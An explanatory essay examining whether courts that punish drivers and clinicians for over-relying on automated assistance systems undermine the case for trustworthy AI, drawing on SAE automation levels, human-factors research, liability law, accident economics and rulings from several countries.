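# Whether courts that punish over-reliance on automation undermine the case for trustworthy AI

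## Assistance systems, reliance and legal fault

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla home near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which can steer, brake and accelerate. He dropped his phone and bent down for it, and the car ran a stop sign, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and badly injured her companion, Dillon Angulo. McGee told a federal court in Miami in 2025 that he "trusted the technology too much," The Dallas Express reported.

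Courts in many countries have held people responsible for trusting a system that then failed. Most of those people were drivers, but lawyers who relied on AI research tools and doctors who used AI readings face a similar problem. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have found that people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. The rulings might weaken the case for building AI that deserves trust, since users have little reason to want a trustworthy machine if they can go to prison for trusting it. They might also strengthen the case or have no bearing on it. Several words in this discussion, starting with "driving", have technical meanings that differ from their everyday ones.

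### Who has to watch the road

Engineers and lawyers mostly describe driving automation with a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the scale, which runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, as with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. At Level 2 the car does both at once. At Level 3 it does all the driving within set limits, such as in a traffic jam, and a human takes over when alerted. A Level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi confined to one city, never needs a human to take over, and a Level 5 system would never need one on any road in any conditions. The level describes the feature in use, so one car may run at Level 2 on a country road and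 at Level 3 in a highway jam.

For questions of fault, the line between Levels 2 and 3 matters most. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout that reproduces SAE's public chart, the person in the driver's seat is driving at Level 2 and below, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and must "constantly supervise" the system. At Level 3, the same person is not driving while the feature is engaged, but must drive when it issues a takeover request. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law-firm guide, calls the human at Level 3 the "fallback-ready user", whereas a Level 2 driver must be able to perform the entire task immediately and without any request. From here on, "assistance system" means Level 2 or below, along with comparable tools outside cars that a human must supervise throughout, and "conditional automation" means Level 3.

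The line is less clear than it looks in the chart. In a consumer table in *Autonomes Fahren*, the German motor insurer HUK-COBURG says Level 3 users may take their hands off the wheel and their eyes off the road, but it still lists "attention" among their duties. Users need to be attentive enough to notice a takeover request.

SAE assigns these roles according to the system's design, not the driver's behavior. In its example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control is neglecting the driver's role but still has it. McGee seems to have seen his position the same way. He told police at the scene, "I was driving, I dropped my phone, and looked down," according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025).

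The level therefore does not measure how well a system drives. A Level 2 system could complete a commute without error every day for a year and still be Level 2, and the driver would still have to supervise it at every moment. To the driver, such a system may feel just like one that needs no supervision.

### Over-reliance and its relatives

Over-reliance, the broadest of the psychological terms, means trusting a system beyond what it can do in the situation at hand. McGee is an example, since he testified that he expected the car to warn him or brake if something lay in its path. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* traces over-reliance to a belief that the system is more competent than it is, and a good record strengthens that belief. Operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. Human-factors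 researchers call over-reliance "misuse" and the opposite error, neglecting automation that would have helped, "disuse."

Automation complacency is checking a system less than needed because it has usually worked. Both experts and novices show it. A doctor at the end of a shift who stops double-checking a normally dependable diagnostic program is complacent. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* lists three conditions that most definitions share: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person checks it less often than some normative rate, and performance fails as a result.

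The phrase "normative rate" matters there because nobody can observe complacency directly. An observer has to compare how often the person looked with how often they should have looked, which requires a prior standard for what was enough. A judge deciding whether a driver was careless also needs a standard, and it may differ from the observer's.

Automation bias occurs when people rely on a machine instead of using other evidence they have. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from earlier work by Mosier and colleagues, covers both errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. *Black Box Warning* gives an example of commission from a study of electrocardiograms, in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation,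 an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Some of the patients then received drugs they did not need.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee those systems "to remain aware" of automation bias, which it defines as a possible tendency to over-rely on the output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias in the Act and, to their knowledge, the first cognitive bias that any EU law has named. They think the definition simplifies decades of research, and they doubt that awareness will do much about causes that lie in the system's design and the work setting.

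Complacency and automation bias overlap, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* treats them as two related causes of misuse, with poor attention central to both. They differ roughly in what the person neglects. A complacent driver does not look at the road, while a doctor with automation bias may study the scan carefully and still adopt the machine's label over the evidence in the image.

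Vigilance decrement is different because it does not require trust. People become less likely to detect rare signals the longer they watch for them. A pilot who would catch a faint instrument fault in the first ten minutes may miss the same fault in the second hour, even while deeply suspicious of the instruments. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1940s, in tasks where people simply watched for signals.

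These distinctions matter for blame because a driver chooses to pick up a phone but does not, in any ordinary sense, choose to lose sensitivity slowly while watching the road. Real cases are hard to sort this way, though. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that it will be difficult to prove automation bias occurred in a given case, partly because for many decisions nobody can say what an unbiased overseer would have decided.

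### Fault in civil and criminal courts

A person who sues another over an accident usually claims negligence. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) set out four conditions for negligence in common-law countries such as the United States and England: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm fell within the duty's scope.

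A breach means falling short of what a reasonable person would have done in the same role. This standard is not a statistical average, so a court may find a lapse unreasonable even if most drivers would have had it. An experiment showing that nearly everyone's attention drifts when they use a reliable machine is therefore not in itself a defense. Gross negligence is a much more serious departure from the standard, such as ignoring an obvious danger to life. The definition varies by country, and in some places gross negligence can lead to heavier damages or prosecution.

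In criminal cases, the state prosecutes, and the result is punishment instead of compensation. Porter and colleagues write that the prosecutor must generally prove both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, which can be intention, recklessness or knowledge. But some regulatory offenses require no guilty mind, and many countries make it a crime to kill or injure through negligence, so a driver who meant no harm can get a criminal record. In common-law countries, the prosecutor must also prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant need only show that the claim is more likely true than not.

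Makers can be negligent too, but claimants often sue them under product liability, which focuses on the product. A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes its maker liable for the harm it causes. Failure to warn is a separate claim that the maker did not tell users enough about the product's dangers or limits. Benavides Leon's family and her injured companion made both claims against Tesla, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025).

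The Florida case also shows why a warning may not keep a design from being found defective. Tesla instructed drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge still ruled that a jury could find the design defective. The judge reasoned that the car let drivers switch Autopilot on elsewhere and that its driver monitoring, the sensors that estimate whether a driver is attentive, arguably did too little.

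Porter and colleagues recommend a test of causation under which a driver and a manufacturer can both be at fault for one crash. An act is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are sufficient for the result. Suppose a driver looks away, and the car has let that driver engage lane-keeping on a road full of junctions. If both were necessary for the crash, each is a cause. In a statement that Fortune (2025) printed, Tesla said before the trial that a distracted driver caused the crash and that Autopilot had nothing to do with it. Under this test, proving the distraction would not have shown that Autopilot played no part.

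When several parties are at fault, many civil courts apply comparative fault, dividing responsibility for the loss by percentage. The Miami jury assigned 33 percent of the responsibility to Tesla, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. The verdict was still under appeal in July 2026.

News reports that a driver was "fully liable" can therefore describe quite different outcomes.

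| What "fully liable" may mean | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal court convicted the driver | The state may punish the driver | Whether the maker owes damages |
| The driver, or the driver's insurer, must pay the victim in full | Where the victim can collect | Whether the payer can recover money from the maker |
| A civil court put 100 percent of the fault on the driver | Who bears the loss among the parties before the court | Whether the driver committed a crime |

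A criminal conviction establishes the defendant's guilt. In many countries it can serve as evidence if someone later sues the defendant, but the manufacturer has not been tried, and a criminal court does not need to divide the fault. Porter and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty. Only she was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures, because prosecutors did not charge the company. Her plea did not settle what anyone owed in damages.

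Full payment to a victim is also a poor guide to who finally bears the cost. HUK-COBURG describes the German arrangement, in which the motor insurer compensates the victim promptly whatever the car's level of automation, then claims the money back from the manufacturer if a vehicle defect caused the accident. The company is an interested party, since its paper argues against shifting the main liability to manufacturers, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that argument. In Germany, the driver's side can therefore owe the full amount at first but bear less of it once the insurer has recovered money from the manufacturer.

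Porter and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for the nearest human operator, who absorbs the legal burden because they are the easiest person to sue. Its moral counterpart is Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone", a human who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Whether a driver fits either description depends partly on whether a person could do the task. Porter and colleagues hold that a role should be practically achievable for whoever has it, and they cite instantaneous takeover of an automated vehicle as an example that fails this test.

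### Trusted and trustworthy

In European policy, the phrase "trustworthy AI" goes back to an expert group that presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) after more than 500 comments on a draft. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements. People must be able to oversee the system and make their own informed decisions. The system must work accurately and securely, with a fallback if something goes wrong, and it must protect personal data. The system and its decisions must be transparent, and everyone who uses it or is subject to it must be treated fairly. It must also benefit society and the environment, and responsibility for its results must be clear.

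A self-assessment checklist for developers followed in July 2020, and Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud note that the AI Act also reflects the seven requirements.

Human oversight comes first on that list. The expert group considered means of oversight part of what made a system trustworthy, though it allowed for several forms, from a human involved in each decision to a human in overall command. Transparency included telling people what the system can and cannot do. In this official sense, a system can be trustworthy and still need supervision. The official sense is broader than the one that matters most for the rulings, in which a trustworthy system deserves the reliance people place in it for stated tasks and conditions.

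*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, a 2026 paper on AI in software development, defines trust as a human decision or disposition to rely on a system, and trustworthiness as the properties of the system that justify relying on it. Either can exist without the other, since people trust systems that do not deserve it and refuse good ones whose workings they cannot see. The researchers John Lee and Katrina See called the state between these extremes "calibrated trust". *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) explains this as a user's confidence matching what the system can actually do.

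*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports a stricter condition from automation research, under which trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. On this view, a driver who relies on a car because of its name or advertising has unwarranted trust, even if the car performs perfectly. The paper also notes a weakness in how researchers measure trust. They typically vary how trustworthy a tool is and record how much people rely on it, which measures reliance but not the reasons for it.

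The qualification about tasks and conditions matters as much as the cause. Autopilot might have been trustworthy enough for McGee to rely on it to hold a lane on a divided highway, but he was relying on it to stop at a T-junction on a two-lane county road, where Tesla had instructed drivers not to use it.

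## The argument that punishing users defeats trustworthy AI

Someone who thinks the rulings against users defeat the purpose of trustworthy AI could argue as follows:

1. When an assistance system fails, courts place the whole loss on the user who trusted it.
2. Users cannot watch a reliable machine closely enough to catch its rare failures.
3. Makers who pay for none of the harm gain little from a safer design.
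4. Makers can therefore sell a system as trustworthy while the law treats trusting it as an offense.

If this argument is right, a maker gains nothing by spending money to deserve trust, and the word "trustworthy" gives a buyer no information about what they can safely do.

Courts sometimes place part of the loss on the maker, as when the Miami jury put 33 percent of the responsibility on Tesla. But a weaker version of the argument could still hold, namely that makers usually pay too little in damages to make them change their designs. How much they would have to pay depends on what safer designs cost and how much harm they prevent.

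The conclusion also depends on what "trusting it" means. A court can penalize McGee for relying on Autopilot on a county road without denying that Autopilot deserves trust on a divided highway. But this defense is easy to make, because the maker of an assistance system can always add that the driver must supervise it at every moment, and then no failure falls within what the maker promised. The same instruction can accompany a car that misses one stopped truck in a hundred or one in ten million.

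### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator in a complex automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the machine's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would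 have been minor "except for human failures."

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, which the autopilot needs, and control passed to two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated planes. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning stopped, so the warning started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones.

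Elish thinks the certification rules for autopilots made blaming the pilots almost inevitable. Under those rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

The Uber crash in Arizona followed a similar course. Within days of Elaine Herzberg's death, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators reported two months later that the software had failed to recognize Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

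Elish does not claim that these operators were blameless, and accepts that the workers at Three Mile Island helped cause the accident and made it worse. Not all automated systems produce moral crumple zones. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the overdoses were not publicized until almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not see that anything was wrong, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. Moral crumple zones are more likely after a sudden, widely reported accident in which an operator visibly failed to act.

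Elish's article is also about public blame, mostly in the United States, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. Elish suggests that public blame may influence official reports and legal rules, but does not test this. The accidents were chosen to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often operators take more than their share of the blame. McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone because he could have stopped the car until he reached for his phone. A driver who was watching the road and had half a second to react would be a much better example.

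### Liability sinks

The most detailed work on the legal version of the problem is about medicine. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compares the clinician to a heat sink, the part that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. Its example is an imagined system that reads a diabetic patient's records and recommends starting insulin. The clinician can accept or override the recommendation, but may not know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. If the recommendation harms the patient, the clinician may be held liable.

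A patient in England would probably sue the clinician instead of the software company. To win a product liability claim, the patient must prove a specific defect, which is expensive when nobody can easily see how the software reached its output. The relevant 1987 statute also does not seem to cover software sold without hardware. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence. If it succeeds, the employer has to pay, so the clinician may not lose any money but will still have been found at fault. A clinician who is held liable can ask the software company to contribute, but must then prove that the company is liable too, and the company's contract may rule out such claims.

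Lawton and colleagues see the same thing in cars. They write that in many Tesla collisions Autopilot switched off less than a second before the impact, and that in Britain the driver would probably still be liable. No driver can take over safely in that time. But a driver who had been watching the road might have seen the danger much earlier, so the timing of the switch-off does not settle who could have prevented the crash.

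Most of the medical evidence consists of lawyers and doctors predicting what courts will do. Fotheringham and Smith, in *Accidental injustice*, expect that clinicians in England and Wales would be solely negligent for harm that software defects cause. The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) describes a hypothetical radiologist who, reassured when an AI system flags nothing on a chest X-ray, misses an abnormality that turns out to be lung cancer. The society thinks the radiologist and the system's maker should both be liable, but fears that under current UK law the radiologist could be liable for everything. The society has an interest in the answer because it defends doctors against such claims. It acknowledges that real claims may take years to appear.

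Liability sinks result partly from how a system is designed. Lawton and colleagues suggest that the diabetes system could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, without recommending a treatment. It would then be fairer to hold clinicians liable, because they would actually have made the decision. This design would be hard to copy in a car, where the system has to steer.

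### What the rulings might achieve

Defenders of the rulings can reply that Autopilot did not warrant the trust McGee placed in it. Courts push users toward calibrated trust when they penalize reliance beyond what a system can do, and they can allow more reliance as systems improve.

This answer works well for a driver who picks up a phone. It works less well as a general account of calibration, because drivers need to know when a system is likely to fail, and they do not learn that from a criminal penalty. The duty to supervise also stays the same no matter how much an assistance system improves.

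A clear rule also protects people outside the car. Benavides Leon had no say in whether McGee used Autopilot. If the driver is liable, a victim can collect from an identifiable person, who usually has insurance, without first proving what was wrong with the software.

But the law can protect victims without leaving the final cost with the driver or the driver's insurer, since the insurer can recover the money from the manufacturer, as in Germany.

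Liability may also give users a reason to demand better systems. People who must pay for crashes should be willing to pay more for a car that crashes less, and makers would then compete on safety even if no court ever held them liable. In medicine the buyer is often a hospital, which pays for its clinicians' negligence, so it has a reason to choose suppliers carefully. But AI providers sometimes use contracts to limit or exclude their responsibility for how their systems perform, as the Medical Protection Society pointed out in the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026).

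### The economics of liability

If users do demand better systems, makers gain from safer design, and the argument's third premise is false. Economists have worked out when this should happen.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), held that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them as far as it fairly can. A precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents is therefore a waste. The loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), notes that this assumes either party could have prevented the accident alone. A driver monitor and an attentive driver may each prevent only some crashes, so it may be worth having both.

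In Shavell's model of care by two parties, the goal is to minimize x + y + p(x, y)h, where x and y are what each party spends on care, p(x, y) is the probability of an accident at those levels of spending, and h is the harm it would cause. Shavell calls the parties injurer and victim, but the same formula applies to a maker and a driver. Each party should spend another dollar on care if it reduces the expected harm by more than a dollar, given what the other is already doing.

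Whether a maker will make its product safer without being liable depends on what buyers know. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, uses the example of food poisoning. If diners know the risk at each restaurant, they will avoid the dirty ones, so restaurants will keep their kitchens clean even if they are not liable. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen cannot charge more for its meals, so it has no reason to do so. A driver who has to pay for crashes is in much the same position as the diner. Over-reliance makes the problem worse, since people who think a car almost never fails will not pay much for protection against its failures.

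In this model, liability can be useful even though people cannot watch a machine perfectly. Shavell distinguishes a driver's general habit of attention, which the driver can control, from attention at a particular instant, which a sneeze or a lapse can interrupt. The threat of liability can improve the habit, but because courts usually see only the instant, they will also find negligent some drivers who are generally attentive but were unlucky.

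Liability affects how much people do something as well as how carefully they do it. Under a negligence rule, careful drivers pay nothing for the accidents they still cause, so they drive too many miles. Similarly, if the manufacturer of a power mower had to pay for every injury to a careful owner, the owner would have no reason to mow less often. Liability also affects how many miles people drive with an assistance system on. Drivers who bear the loss will use the system less, which is good if it is dangerous and bad if it is safer than the driver alone. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can get both parties to choose the right amount of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss.

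Some accidents happen even when everyone takes proper care. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, find that dividing those losses can work better than putting them all on one party, for instance when both parties are about equally good at reducing the risk. They also distinguish the ability to avoid a risk from the ability to bear it. A driver may be best placed to decide not to go out in fog, while a carmaker can more easily absorb a large loss.

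### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that crashes cause an expected loss of $2,000 a year per car. Extra effort by the driver costs $300 a year in fatigue and lost comfort, and saves $200 in crash losses. A better driver monitor costs the maker $100 a year and saves $1,000. The total cost is lowest with the monitor and without the extra effort, at $1,000 in crash losses plus $100 for the monitor, or $1,100.

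If the driver bears the whole loss and buyers cannot judge monitors, the driver will not spend $300 to save $200, and the maker will not spend $100 because the $1,000 it would save is someone else's. Putting the loss on the driver therefore changes nobody's behavior, and the total stays at $2,000.

If the maker bears a third of the loss, the monitor saves the maker about $333 and costs $100, so the maker installs it. The total falls to $1,100. Any share above 10 percent would have been enough, so courts could change designs while leaving most of the loss with drivers.

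Even when drivers bear the full cost of crashes, buyers who know the risk can lead the maker to install the monitor. They will pay up to $1,000 more for a car that has it, and the maker can supply it for $100. But a buyer who thinks that crashes cost only $150 a year, and that the monitor would halve that cost, will pay at most $75 for it, so the maker will leave it out.

If driver effort saves $1,500 instead of $200, the savings from effort and from the monitor must overlap, because together they exceed the $2,000 loss. If the monitor only rouses inattentive drivers, it adds nothing when the driver is already making the effort. Effort alone then has the lowest total cost, $300 for the effort plus $500 in remaining losses, and a driver who bears the whole loss will choose it. Putting the whole loss on the maker would now be a mistake, because the maker would install the monitor and the driver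 would relax.

| Who bears the loss | Total cost if effort saves $200 | Total cost if effort saves $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver bears all; buyers cannot judge monitors | $2,000 (neither precaution) | $800 (effort only) |
| Maker bears a third | $1,100 (monitor only) | $800 (effort only) |
| Driver bears all; buyers know the risk | $1,100 (monitor only) | $800 (effort only) |
| Maker bears all | $1,100 (monitor only) | $1,100 (monitor only) |

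The second column of costs depends on the assumption about overlap. If the monitor also halved the remaining $500 for attentive drivers, using both precautions would be best, at a total cost of $650. A driver who bore the whole loss would still make the effort, but the maker would have no reason to add the monitor unless buyers would pay for it. Even bearing a third of the loss would not give the maker enough reason, since it would spend $100 to save only $83.

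### Facts that would decide between the cases

The most important fact is how many crashes drivers can prevent by trying harder, and how burdensome that effort is. If people cannot stay attentive however hard they try, the real situation is closer to the version in which effort saves $200. It also matters whether the threat of punishment makes drivers try harder, since they already have a strong reason to avoid being hurt. Another important fact is how many crashes the maker can prevent through better monitoring, including among drivers who are already paying attention.

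Another question is whether buyers can tell safer systems from less safe ones. Most drivers pay premiums instead of bearing crash losses directly, so an insurer that charged less for cars with good monitors would give buyers a reason to choose those cars even if the buyers knew nothing about the risk.

The last is the share of the loss that makers expect to pay after appeals, settlements and insurers' claims against them. In the version where effort saves $200 and buyers cannot judge monitors, a maker that expected to pay 5 percent of the loss would leave the monitor out, but one that expected to pay 15 percent would install it.

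## Rulings against drivers who trusted the system

The argument assumes that when a system fails, courts place the whole loss on the user who trusted it. Criminal and traffic rulings look like good evidence for this. Courts in eight countries have held people responsible for what a car did while it was steering itself, and none of the courts discussed here accepted trust in the system as a defense.

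But a criminal court decides only whether someone broke a rule, and most of the rules in these cases, such as staying sober and obeying the speed limit, apply to every driver. The drivers cited the system as an excuse, but switching it on was not the offense in any of the cases. In many of them the system had not malfunctioned, so there was no system failure to blame on anyone.

These are also the cases that reached newspapers and law journals, which rarely cover a decision not to prosecute. They show how courts reason, but not how often drivers who rely on Autopilot end up in court.

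### Drivers who said the car was driving

A man in his forties told the Uppsala District Court in Sweden that he had typed in a destination and his Tesla had then driven him there. He had no driver's license, and police had caught him three times. According to Alvarez (2026), in *Unlicensed Tesla driver attempts to use the unsupervised FSD excuse*, he said he could just as well have sat in the back and had chosen the driver's seat because it was closer to the infotainment screen.

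The court ruled that the defendant was the driver because he had set the car in motion and interacted with its controls. It convicted him of three counts of aggravated driving without a license and fined him a total of 5,000 kronor (about $540) in day-fines, which Swedish courts scale to income. He will also lose the car.

In the Netherlands, the trend-watcher Vincent Everts contested two fines for holding a phone at the wheel of his Tesla, arguing that Autopilot had been driving. Electrek's *Tesla driver unsuccessfully tries to get out of tickets using Autopilot defense* reported that a district court rejected this argument. On July 31, 2019, the Arnhem-Leeuwarden Court of Appeal ruled that Everts was the driver and should not have been holding a phone. The court could not establish whether Autopilot had been on for one of the two fines, but that can hardly have mattered, since he would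 have been the driver either way.

Under SAE's scale, the human is also the driver when a Level 2 system is on. Neither man had to watch the road unusually well to stay within the law, since one needed a license and the other needed to put his phone down.

### Drunk, asleep or out of the seat

The most authoritative ruling is a guiding case that China's Supreme People's Court published on February 13, 2026. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) describes the case. After drinking, a driver surnamed Wang switched on his car's assisted driving, used an illegally installed device to get around its driver monitoring, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The car stopped near its destination and blocked the road, and passers-by called the police.

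A court in Zhejiang province convicted a driver named Wang of dangerous driving in a case involving a device that imitated the grip of a hand on the steering wheel, according to The Star's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology*. The court sentenced him to a month and 15 days of detention and fined him 4,000 yuan, about $580.

Guiding cases have a special status in Chinese courts, which do not treat every judgment as a precedent. *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*, a post on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, calls them the most persuasive type of case and quotes a former judge who describes them as "de facto binding". When a new case resembles a guiding case in its basic facts and applicable law, the court should refer to the guiding case's main points in its judgment. MLex's *China 'guiding case' sets criminal liability for intoxicated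 drivers using assisted driving* (2026) reports that the top court had never before set out how to determine criminal liability when an assistance system was in use.

The principle in Wang's case is much broader than its facts. The court wrote that an assistance system cannot replace the driver, who stays responsible for safety after switching it on. Taken literally, that applies even to a sober driver who is watching the road when the car suddenly swerves. The Star describes the ruling as a nationwide legal standard, but a lower court has to refer to a guiding case only when the facts are similar. Wang was drunk and asleep in the passenger seat, so a court could follow the guiding case and still acquit a sober driver who had both hands on the wheel.

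Other Chinese convictions resemble Wang's. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported on a drunk driver named Duan, who slept while his car drove more than 100 kilometers on the highway. The car then stopped in a traffic lane, which led to a rear-end collision that injured several people. Duan received the same detention and fine as Wang, who had hurt nobody, but the court also ordered Duan to pay compensation. *Wuhan's First Drunk Driving Case Involving L2 Driver Assistance System* (Internet Info Agency, 2026) describes another drunk driver, whose car stopped at an intersection after he fell asleep. He also received detention and a fine.

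The Shaoxing case of a driver named Qiu is the most useful of these for thinking about trust. He had been drinking with friends and decided not to hire someone to drive him home because he believed the assistance system would get him there safely. He fell asleep on the way, and the system stopped the car when he did not respond, Internet Info Agency reported. This is clearly over-reliance, but Qiu made his mistake before he got into the car, when he decided to drive. A person can avoid that mistake without being good at monitoring an automated system.

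The same goes for Bhavesh Patel, a British driver whom another motorist filmed in the passenger seat of his Tesla on the M1 in 2017. Patel pleaded guilty to dangerous driving and was banned from driving, according to The Verge Today's *British Tesla driver banned after caught in the passenger seat*. A German case from December 2022 involved a police stop rather than a conviction. Police tried to stop a Tesla on the A70 and found its driver asleep. InsideEVs' *Tesla Driver Falls Asleep On Autobahn, Autopilot Drives For 15 Mins* reported that he slept for 15 minutes before he heard the patrol car's horn, and that officers found a device for defeating the car's monitoring in the footwell.

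Sleep is harder to classify when the driver has not been drinking or tampering with anything. In January 2024 a man who delivered cars for a living fell asleep in a Tesla Model X on the E4 highway near Linköping, Sweden. Vi Bilägare's *Sleeping Tesla driver caught on Swedish highway* (2024) reports that the car continued for about 25 miles while police tried to wake him. When he woke, the Tesla turned sharply right, and the police car had to swerve and brake to avoid it.

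A court convicted a driver of reckless driving after he fell asleep with Autopilot on. He told police that he had not slept the night before and was under pressure to deliver the car, and that having Autopilot had made him "very comfortable." He fell asleep involuntarily, but he had chosen to set out after a night without sleep, and Autopilot probably made that choice easier. It may also have saved his life, since the car might well have left the road with only ordinary cruise control.

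The most serious case of this kind happened in Japan. In 2018 a motorcyclist had an accident on a highway with no shoulder, and his friends and several other people were standing in the right-hand lane. A Tesla approached with Autopilot on while its driver dozed. The car ahead moved into the left lane, so the Tesla had no moving vehicle to follow, a situation that assistance systems are known to handle badly. The Tesla drove into the group, killing a man named Umeda and seriously injuring one of his friends.

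On March 31, 2020, the Yokohama District Court ruled that the dozing man, not Autopilot, was the driver. It sentenced him to three years' imprisonment for failing to keep the car under control. Unlike the Chinese systems, which brought sleeping drivers to a stop, Autopilot reached a limit while the driver was asleep. Under the causation test that Porter and colleagues recommend, the driver's sleep and the system's limit could both be causes of Umeda's death. Umeda's family later sued Tesla in California.

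### A second task

Everts held his phone without incident, but George McGee killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Florida when he bent down for his phone. On the criminal side, McGee paid only a $1,000 fine, according to Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash*, which calls this "little more than a slap on the wrist".

Rafaela Vasquez had a stronger claim to sympathy than either of them, because watching the machine was her job. She was the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car was a prototype, not an assistance system sold to the public, but she had the same duty to supervise it as a Level 2 driver. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. Her lawyers said that a television show was playing on her personal phone, but that she was reading work messages on another phone instead of watching it. In 2023 she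 pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, had concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her personal phone. It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash. The company had assessed the risks of its tests poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively, and lacked adequate means of dealing with their automation complacency, and it had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The other contributing factors the board listed were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

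The investigators took the research on complacency seriously but still put the operator, Vasquez, first among the causes because she had taken up a second task. If she had watched the road all evening and reacted too late out of monotony, Uber's failings would have looked much more like the main explanation.

The board was not deciding guilt, and its findings do not bind a criminal court, but they show how much a conviction can leave out. Most of the causes the board listed were things only Uber or the state could have changed, and Vasquez's probation did not address them.

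### Trust in a function that failed

In the cases most relevant to the argument, a driver relied on the car to do something that it did not do. One evening in March, police measured a Tesla leaving the Nøstved Tunnel in Norway at 90 kilometers per hour. That is the normal limit there, but workers had closed a lane, and the limit had dropped first to 70 and then to 50. The driver told the court that there had been no signs and that Autopilot, which he had set to follow the speed limit, had failed to slow down.

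Carscoops' *Man Banned From Driving After Blaming His Tesla For Doing The Speeding* (2025) reports that the court held that drivers must know the speed limit at all times and that it is "negligent to rely blindly on the car's technical systems being correctly set". Neither the road authorities nor other drivers had reported any problem with the signs. The court found gross negligence, fined the driver 16,500 kroner (about $1,615) plus 2,000 kroner in costs, and suspended his license for nine months.

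Here the driver does seem to have been punished for ordinary trust. He was not drunk or asleep, and he may well have been watching the road. Still, the court did not demand anything very difficult. He had a speedometer in front of him and a closed lane beside him, and the speed limit had changed twice. Drivers without automation notice such things every day, and they get the same fine when they don't.

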